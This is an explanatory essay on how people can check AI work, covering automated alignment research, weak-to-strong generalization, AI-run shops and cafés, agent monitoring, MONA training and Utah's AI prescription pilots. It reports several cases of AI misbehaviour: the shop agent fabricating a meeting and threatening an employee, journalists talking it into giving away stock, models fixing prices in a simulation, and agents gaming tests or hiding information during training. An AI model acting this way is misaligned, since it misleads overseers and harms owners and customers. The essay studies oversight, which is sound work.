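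Carlsmith focuses mainly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks that much of it is ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and that formal methods such as mathematical proof can check some of the rest. He therefore proposes automating these parts first. The automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research, such as AI debate, and on detecting AI systems that secretly pursue power. People would use those methods to automate the conceptual work safely. The plan requires AI systems to be only as good as top human experts.

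He also separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook may trust it because professors wrote it. People routinely judge their colleagues' work this way, since colleagues are usually trying to do good research. They have less evidence about the process behind an AI system's work, so they have to examine the work itself more closely.

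Human evaluation of empirical science is also less reliable than Carlsmith's argument may suggest. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Science can tolerate this because other researchers later find out whether a result holds by repeating it or building on it. But that can take years, and Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research partly because there may not be that much time.

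### Delegating a field that nobody can judge

John Wentworth, whose doubts that checking is generally easy were described in the first section, argued in 2023 against handing alignment research to AI. He pointed out that people who hire experts in a field they don't understand often get poor work, because they can't tell good work from bad and may not know what to ask for. On this view, people have to understand alignment much better before they can safely delegate it. Carlsmith acknowledges that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, which supports Wentworth's argument.

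One reply is that people often delegate work they can't judge. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique but can check the surgeon's training and results. This works for surgery because other surgeons can judge the technique and everyone can see whether patients recover. Conceptual alignment research doesn't have either kind of evidence yet.

Carlsmith's better reply is that people could solve the alignment problem without AI only if they could recognise good work, since researchers evaluate their own and each other's ideas as they go. Anyone who thinks people can't judge the research should therefore also doubt that people could do it unaided. This is a strong point against anyone who wants to leave the work to human researchers, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth, because a group that can judge its own ideas may still miss the bad ones among thousands of papers from a system trained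 to satisfy reviewers.

Carlsmith adds that the same difficulty will slow the automation of other valuable work, so companies have good reason to solve it. He finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and the solutions may come too late.

In the NeurIPS study, experts identified bad work in days without redoing the research, but they had already spent months on the same questions. A team that delegates a question to save those months will not have judges with that experience. Wentworth's objection therefore looks right for conceptual work today. Carlsmith's order of work is a sensible response because it starts where competent judges exist, but it depends on progress in empirical research making conceptual work easier to judge.

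### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

People could also train and test an AI system on tasks they can check, then rely on that track record when giving it similar tasks they can't check. Researchers can study whether this works by taking tasks with known answers and hiding the answers from the trainer.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this by having a weak model train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training an AI system more capable than themselves. They called the result *weak-to-strong generalization*. The weak model labelled the examples, mistakes included, and the strong model learned from those labels. To measure success, Burns and colleagues calculated the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

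recovered share = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak model).

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 90% of the time when trained on true answers and 80% when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak labels then recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points in the gap, or about 67%. The strong model can outperform the weak one because it may already have the relevant knowledge from earlier training, in which case the labels mainly show it which task to do. It may also find the correct pattern easier to learn than the weak model's scattered mistakes.

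Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about a quarter of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when they also rewarded GPT-4 for sticking to its own confident answers. Of the tasks they tried, the closest to judging research was predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, and plain training on the weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

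*Easy-to-hard generalization* trains on accurate labels, but only for easier problems. In 2024 Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used those graders to supervise solutions to the harder levels. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that this relies on evaluation being easier than generation. It also helps that a hard mathematics problem has a right answer in the same sense as an easy one. A weak argument about future AI systems may differ from a good one in ways that a grader can't learn from easier problems.

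In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues went further and removed the supervisor by having a model label the training examples itself, choosing labels that made sense together. On three tests, including one on checking answers to school mathematics problems, training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones. The method can only bring out concepts the model has already learned, and it failed when the target was an arbitrary preference that the model had no basis for inferring.

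By April 2026, Wen and others at Anthropic were using AI agents to look for better weak-to-strong methods. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. Unlike the agents in the NeurIPS study, these had a score to improve, which may explain much of their success. But a program can compute that score only for questions with known answers, so a high score doesn't show whether the method works on questions whose answers are unknown.

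### How the transfer can fail unnoticed

Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If the mistakes are random, a strong student trained on those labels may learn the true pattern and get nearly everything right, while agreeing with the supervisor only 70% of the time. If instead the mistakes all concern one recognisable kind of question, such as research proposals that sound rigorous but can't work, the student can learn to repeat them. It would then agree with the supervisor on everything but be right only 70% of the time. Someone without the true answers can see only the agreement, so they would prefer the worse student.

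People's mistakes about research are probably more like the second kind. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their strong model imitated a weak model's errors. They also noted that models have read many human examples of the tasks in the experiments, which would not be true of tasks beyond human ability.

An AI system may also behave differently on tasks nobody can check. If it can recognise checkable tasks, it can do honest work on all of them and still cut corners elsewhere, and more testing on checkable tasks will not reveal this. Testers can partly address the problem with questions from unpublished research, which can look open to the system even though the testers already know a good answer. But this method only covers questions that people have managed to answer.

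### Experts who only rule answers out

Some questions have a definite answer but span so many fields that no single expert can give it. Yin and colleagues propose asking each expert only whether the answer lies in their own field, an approach they call partitioned human supervision. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the illness does not involve the heart.

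Take 400 difficult cases, each with an illness of the heart, lungs, nerves or digestive system. For each case, a program picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the illness belongs to that specialist's field. About 100 will answer yes, which settles the case, and 300 will answer no. Suppose that in 15 of those 300 cases the AI system had named the field that the specialist ruled out. A wrong diagnosis can fall in any of three fields, and the specialist has ruled out one of the three at random, so about a third of the AI system's mistakes come to light. Fifteen exposed mistakes therefore suggest about 45 in total, or an accuracy of 85%. In general,

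accuracy = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2),

where K is the number of options and q is the share of the AI system's answers that avoid the option ruled out. Here K is 4 and q is 285/300, or 0.95.

Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer. By Yin and colleagues' formula, the 300 exclusions give about as much information as 90 full diagnoses, and the estimate of 85% could easily be off by seven points either way. The estimate also magnifies the specialists' errors. Each time a specialist wrongly rules out a correct answer from the AI system, this adds about three mistakes to the system's estimated total, and would add nine if there were ten options.

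Yin and colleagues tested the approach on medical and financial questions and used the estimated accuracy to improve an AI system automatically. The estimate describes the system's average performance, so it builds a track record but doesn't show whether a particular diagnosis is right. The method also requires a fixed list of options with exactly one correct answer, which most research questions lack. A research plan can fail because its statistics assume something false about the biology, even though a statistician and a biologist might each find nothing wrong with their own part.

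## Letting an AI run a shop for months

An owner can judge a plan for running a shop from its accounts, without a panel of experts, but only after spending the money. In 2025 Anthropic began letting Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office to see how an AI system handles this kind of work.

### The first month

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, restocked it and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model's instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it kept notes on things like the cash balance.

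The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of cubes to sell for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

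Customers pointed out some of Claudius's mistakes, but it did not always correct them. One told Claudius that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, but it kept charging for the drink. Another questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

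The strangest errors began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It stopped after writing a note about a meeting, also invented, in which Anthropic's security staff explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anyone who later checked the shop's history against the agent's notes would have found a tidy but false explanation.

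### More tools and an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, for which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

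It is hard to tell which change improved the shop's results, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same period. Many employees had also tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

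A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was less successful as Claudius's manager. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it was a weak check. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. One message gave a revenue target of $15,000, with $2,649.20 earned and $12,287.25 to go, but those two amounts add up to $63.55 less than the target.

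Some mistakes would not have shown up in the accounts. An engineer proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, with the shop and the customer settling any difference from the market price. Cash was enthusiastic. If the market price had risen from the agreed 65 cents a pound to 80 cents, the shop would have lost only $60, and if it had fallen, the shop would have made a profit. But another employee happened to know that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and stopped the deal. Profit is easy to measure, but it doesn't capture whether a shop obeys the law, or much else that an owner would care about.

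### Larger businesses

Andon Labs has since given AI agents bigger budgets. In San Francisco, Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a corporate card and a shop on a three-year lease. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) covered the shop in April 2026. By August it had made sales but no profit (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to look up its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

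A café in Stockholm shows how much the assessment of a business can depend on its timing. An AI agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, manages the café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that it took more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days. Mona had also arranged two one-off deals worth a total of $1,269, one for 300 prepaid coffees and one for naming a pastry after a company. In May, AP (2026) put total sales above $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. By June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor remaining out of 300,000, a loss of 93.8% (Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives the starting sum as about $28,000).

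That loss makes the management look worse than it was, because much of the money went on one-time set-up costs (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*). But set-up costs can't explain the daily figures from November. On most days the café had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Even this is weak evidence about any particular AI system, because Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 along the way, new cafés often fail, and nobody ran a similar café under a human manager for comparison.

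The staff noticed many of Mona's mistakes because they had to deal with the goods. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

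| Error | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop agreed to an illegal onion contract | An employee | Before the deal went ahead |
| Office shop offered an employee $10 an hour as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage | Another employee | During the negotiation |
| Office shop announced that an employee had become its chief executive | The people running the experiment | After the announcement |
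| San Francisco shop forgot its attendance policy | Andon Labs | After months of lateness |
| Café ordered eggs it could not cook | Baristas | After the order |

This sort of checking depends on someone nearby who knows better and has a reason to speak up, and customers who benefit from a mistake have no such reason. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test the system, the journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

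### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

It would be better to find the mistakes before spending the money. Computer scientists can do this for plans in a formal model, which lists every possible action with its conditions and effects. A *plan validator* is a program that simulates the plan step by step from the initial situation. If a step's conditions hold, the validator applies the step's effects and moves on. At the end, it checks whether the goal has been met.

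Suppose a shop starts with $50 and an empty fridge that holds 30 cans:

| Step | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 24 cans for $24 | $24 in cash, room for 24 cans | $26 and 24 cans |
| Sell 20 cans at $3 each | 20 cans in stock | $86 and 4 cans |
| Buy 30 cans for $30 | $30 in cash, room for 30 cans | Rejected, because there is room for only 26 |

Checking a plan takes time roughly proportional to its number of steps, so even a plan with thousands of steps is quick to check. Finding a plan can be far harder. In general, deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

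In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed pairing language models with validators of this kind. The model suggests a plan, the validator reports what is wrong with it, and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 found valid plans for 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised the block problems by renaming things, it found valid plans for only about 10%. Later models plan much better, but the safety of the arrangement doesn't depend on the model. As long as the validator is sound, a weaker model gets fewer plans accepted, but the accepted plans are no worse.

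The guarantee covers only the world that the formal model describes. The validator in the example accepts the sale of 20 cans at $3 because the shop has 20 cans and the model doesn't include the free Coke in the next fridge. Somebody could add a rule about demand and another that eggs need a stove. The second would have stopped Mona's order before the café paid for it. But people have to think of each rule in advance, and few would have thought of onion futures. A shop's plan also depends on how other people respond, and Claudius's customers tried to be unpredictable. Anthropic's forced procedure works better here because it looks up the actual price just before the agent commits to a quote, so nobody has to predict it months earlier.

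Developers can also test an agent in a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. A simulation can be repeated, unlike a year at a real café, but it includes only the difficulties its designers put in. The final balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices in a version with competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but an owner could not tell from that number alone whether any of it came from fixing prices.

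### Checking along the way

When nobody can check the whole plan in advance, the agent can stop at intervals for someone to check its work so far. Suppose a plan has 200 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the agent had to start over after every failed attempt, it would need about seven and a half attempts on average, or nearly 1,500 steps.

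Now suppose a perfect check takes place every 20 steps, and the agent repeats any block of 20 that contains a mistake. A block succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The ten blocks therefore take about 12 attempts (10/0.82), instead of the 10 a flawless agent would need. The checks cut the work from nearly 1,500 steps to about 245.

This depends on mistakes showing up at the next check. If they showed up only at every fifth check, the agent would have to redo five blocks whenever a check failed, and the plan would take about 27 block attempts. If they showed up only at the end, it would take 75, the same as with no intermediate checks. The café's overstocked shelf was visible within days, but the effects of a menu that slowly drives customers away may not be visible for months.

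The calculation also assumes that the agent can go back and repeat a block. Suppose one mistake in ten is permanent, such as money lost for good or a customer who never returns. About 2% of blocks then contain a permanent mistake. Even a perfect check after every block would come too late to prevent these, so the chance of finishing the plan without a permanent mistake is only about 79%.

Steps that cannot be undone therefore need a check beforehand. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could browse suppliers' websites but could not pay, so it had to go through a person before every purchase. Such checks take little human effort if only a few steps are irreversible and people can tell which ones. Telling which ones is the harder part. Paying a supplier is an obvious case, but accepting a booking looks like routine work, and Mona booked a 150-person event without telling the staff.

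Repeating a block doesn't help, either, if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Each new attempt has an 82% chance of success only if it is independent of the earlier ones. Claudius went back to discount codes after agreeing that they made no sense, which suggests that its errors were often habitual rather than random. After two or three failures of the same kind, it makes more sense to change the procedure or give the task to a person.

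### Can people find the mistakes?

None of these checks is perfect if people have to find mistakes by reading what the agent did. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's staff could still monitor almost every customer interaction by hand, but not all of the agents' reasoning, messages to each other and tool use, so they used language models to monitor the rest.

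*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in much shorter tasks. The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that controls a web browser and displays a *trace*, a record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Users can change the plan or take over the browser, and they must approve any irreversible action before the system takes it.

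In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

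The person and the agent together got more than half of the attempts wrong. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. A reader would have had to notice this missing step, which is hard to do from a list of the actions the agent did take. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive, and some changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on.

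The second study, again with twelve people, compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A summary based on the task's requirements helped them find errors best, followed by one based on citations, then a flowchart of the agent's process. They also liked the flowchart least. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain one that went wrong.

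The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it with twelve participants. People found errors faster (Hedges' *g* = 0.65, a difference between averages in standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve participants are too few for precise figures, but the combination is worrying because a supervisor who finishes sooner and feels more confident may give the agent more freedom without having caught any more of its mistakes.

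All of this involved tasks that fit into a session of about an hour. A shop's records cover months, and the entry that explains a loss in June may date from March.

### Training agents to take steps that people can judge

Developers could instead train agents in a way that gives them less reason to follow plans that people don't understand. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this called MONA (unrelated to the café's manager), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

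In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. An agent can therefore learn a series of steps that each look harmless but together earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. If r is the reward at each step and a is the approval, the credit for the action at step t is

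ordinary training: r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA: r(t) + a(t).

Suppose an agent running a shop emails a rival, and the two secretly agree on prices, which earns the shop $300 over the following months. Ordinary training rewards the email with $300 unless somebody discovers the agreement. MONA rewards the email only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. The later profit never counts towards the email's reward, so the overseer doesn't have to discover the agreement.

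Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the later reward for passing had no influence on them, so the model had no reason to make them easy. In the second, the model handled loan applications, and the training data was biased against some nationalities. The model had to prepare each application without passing on the applicant's nationality, and then decide whether to approve the loan. Ordinary training taught it to pass on the nationality in a hidden form, which MONA prevented.

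The third was a simple simulated world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box. Agents with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. MONA agents pushed in only one box, as the designers wanted, though this earned them less of the reward used in training.

MONA can also discourage good steps, because the overseer may not see why they are good. Suppose that giving away free samples costs a shop $50 today and brings in an extra $200 later. Ordinary training gives the samples a credit of $150. If the overseer expects them to bring in $120, MONA gives them a credit of $70, and the agent still learns to offer them. If the overseer expects only $30, the credit is −$20, and the agent learns to avoid a profitable step. An agent trained with MONA can still plan ahead, but mostly in ways its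 overseer already finds promising.

Two of the three experiments had only two steps and the third took place on a small grid, so they provide little evidence about a business that runs for months. MONA also does not prevent an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step. If the overseer approved requests as readily as Seymour Cash did, the agent would learn to keep making them.

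## Loosening checks on AI prescriptions in Utah

Approving every step takes a lot of time, so overseers may be tempted to check everything at first and then less as a clean record builds up. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, then reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

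Nolla's pilot has run for only two months, so most of the evidence comes from an earlier one. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the system looks up the current prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a physician. The review stages in the table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

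| | Renewals (Doctronic) | New acne prescriptions (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190, including blood thinners and antidepressants | A short list of topical treatments |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

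### What a clean record shows

Suppose the AI makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3%, a clean run of 100 would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so 100 clean cases are good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. In general, the highest error rate that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this gives

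p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds at 95% confidence. If the system makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.6% after 500 patients and 0.24% after the 1,250 patients in the first two stages of the renewals pilot. A single mistake in 500 cases raises the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

Each limit can also be used to estimate how many patients the next stage puts at risk. If Nolla's AI made no mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. The figure for renewals is also 12, because their second stage is also four times the size of the first.

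These limits are quite useful for ordinary medicine, because doctors make mistakes too. If doctors got 1% of acne prescriptions wrong, 300 cases without an error would be enough to show that the AI was probably no worse.

Rare harms are much harder to rule out. If the AI's choices seriously injured one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such injuries in the first 500 patients. At that rate, a service that went on to treat a million people would seriously injure about 100 of them.

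The rule also relies on future patients resembling past ones. Rosacea, for example, looks like acne, but some acne treatments make it worse. If ten of the first 500 patients had rosacea and the AI treated all ten correctly, it could still get a quarter of such cases wrong on average. Those errors would affect only 0.5% of patients at first. If a new advertising campaign raised the share of patients with rosacea from 2% to 20%, the overall error rate would rise to 5% without any change in the AI.

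The agreement on renewals counts the first 250 patients across all medicines, which is little more than one patient per medicine. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The difference matters for a blood thinner like apixaban, because a wrong decision can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding. If only ten of the 250 patients were on blood thinners and the review found no errors, the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 26%. With 250 patients on blood thinners, the limit would be 1.2%.

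Doctronic plans to regularly update the system's guidelines and use patients' outcomes in further training, but the review stages count patients regardless of which version treated them. Strictly, the rule of three applies only to the version that produced the record. A company that replaced its model after every 100 patients would never have direct evidence that the current model's error rate was below 3%. It could easily run each new version on all the cases that physicians had already reviewed, much as Bun's developers ran their old tests on the new program. This would catch many faults, but only for patients like the earlier ones.

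Continuing to review a sample of renewals is supposed to catch mistakes the first stages missed. But if physicians review a random 10%, the AI will make ten mistakes on average before one turns up in the sample, or twenty if they review 5%. That may be acceptable when the mistake is renewing a skin cream that doesn't work.

### Results from the renewals pilot

Physicians had safety concerns about some of the AI's decisions in the renewals pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic gave the state and that journalists later obtained. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the cases that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had concerns about safety. The rate is uncertain because the summary doesn't give the number of reviewed cases, but 13 would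 be 0.6% of all requests, or 2.2% of 600. These concerns don't show that any patients were harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events.

Doctronic also reports that its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time. The American College of Physicians objected in a letter that agreement rates alone can't establish that the system is safe to use independently. One reason is that if physicians would approve 97% of the requests they saw, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 97% of the time. Doctronic's system was more selective, recommending renewal in 72% of cases in the early data and passing the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

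*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, that the system was generally too cautious, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks. Comparing the AI with the reviewers is a fairer test than looking only at its 97% agreement rate. But an AI that disagrees with doctors as often as they disagree with each other may still occasionally do something dangerous, even if the doctors' own disagreements are mostly over harmless matters of judgement. The risk ratings are therefore more informative than the agreement rate.

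Reviewers can also miss mistakes. If they catch a fraction c of them, a clean record of n cases limits the error rate to about 3/(c·n). With 500 cases and reviewers who catch 80% of mistakes, the limit is 0.75%, compared with 0.6% if they caught every mistake. If they caught only 9%, as Huang and colleagues estimated for the clinician reading chest X-rays, it would be 6.7%. A clean record sets no limit on the rate of mistakes that reviewers never notice.

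Missing information can cause mistakes of that kind. Patients need blood tests to safely take levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the renewals list. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI can see laboratory results or a doctor's notes. The AI can ask whether the patient has had the tests, but if the patient misremembers, a physician who reads only the AI's record of the conversation will make the same mistake.

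The state considered this problem in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, and compares the AI's renewals with ordinary renewals in American medicine. The comparison is reasonable, since doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. The slides later listed changes to the pilot, including better requirements for health records and the removal of one drug.

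On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board had learned of the pilot from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that each stage had to show consistent safety before the next could start.

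This was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but the board worried about what would happen once physicians no longer approved each renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with its AI, but sets no minimum rate. With a rule such as "no serious mistake in 1,000 cases for each class of drug", the board would have known what evidence the state would demand.

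The early data also came from physicians working for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has since started an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians, who could find mistakes the company's physicians missed, particularly if they can see more of each patient's history.

### One failure in a billion hours

An error rate of 0.6% would be intolerable in the software that controls an airliner. To satisfy aviation regulators, engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone could not establish such a low failure rate: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*,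 by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

The calculation is the same as for prescriptions, with hours in place of patients. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T. Showing that λ is below one per billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years, and a change to the software could require restarting the test.

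Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no other information about a system, t hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 500 prescriptions without a failure, there is about a 50% chance that the next 500 will also have none, and about a 9% chance that the next 5,000 will. Knowing how the system works could justify more confidence than the record alone.

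Two less reliable programs could together reach the target if their failures were independent. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each program would take 300,000 hours, which 34 copies could complete in a year. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show the failures to be independent without the same impossible amount of testing. In an earlier experiment, in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

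Aviation authorities therefore judge how people built and checked the software. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. At the strictest level, developers must meet 71 objectives. They must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. People other than the developers must do some of the checking. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the wheels are turning and the plane is on the ground", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true and two with just one of them true.

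Nobody has shown that meeting these objectives keeps failures below one per billion hours, and meeting them can't make up for a bad specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the nose down as designed, but the design relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. A large AI model would fall short of the standard much earlier, because developers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers among the billions that determine its behaviour.

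Reactor designers limit how reliable they must show the software to be. A protection system only has to act when something goes wrong, so its target is a limit on the chance of failure each time it has to act. Showing that this chance is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is feasible. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the computerised protection system also has a backup that doesn't use computers. This backup is much less likely to share a software fault than a second program would be.

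### Limiting what the AI can do

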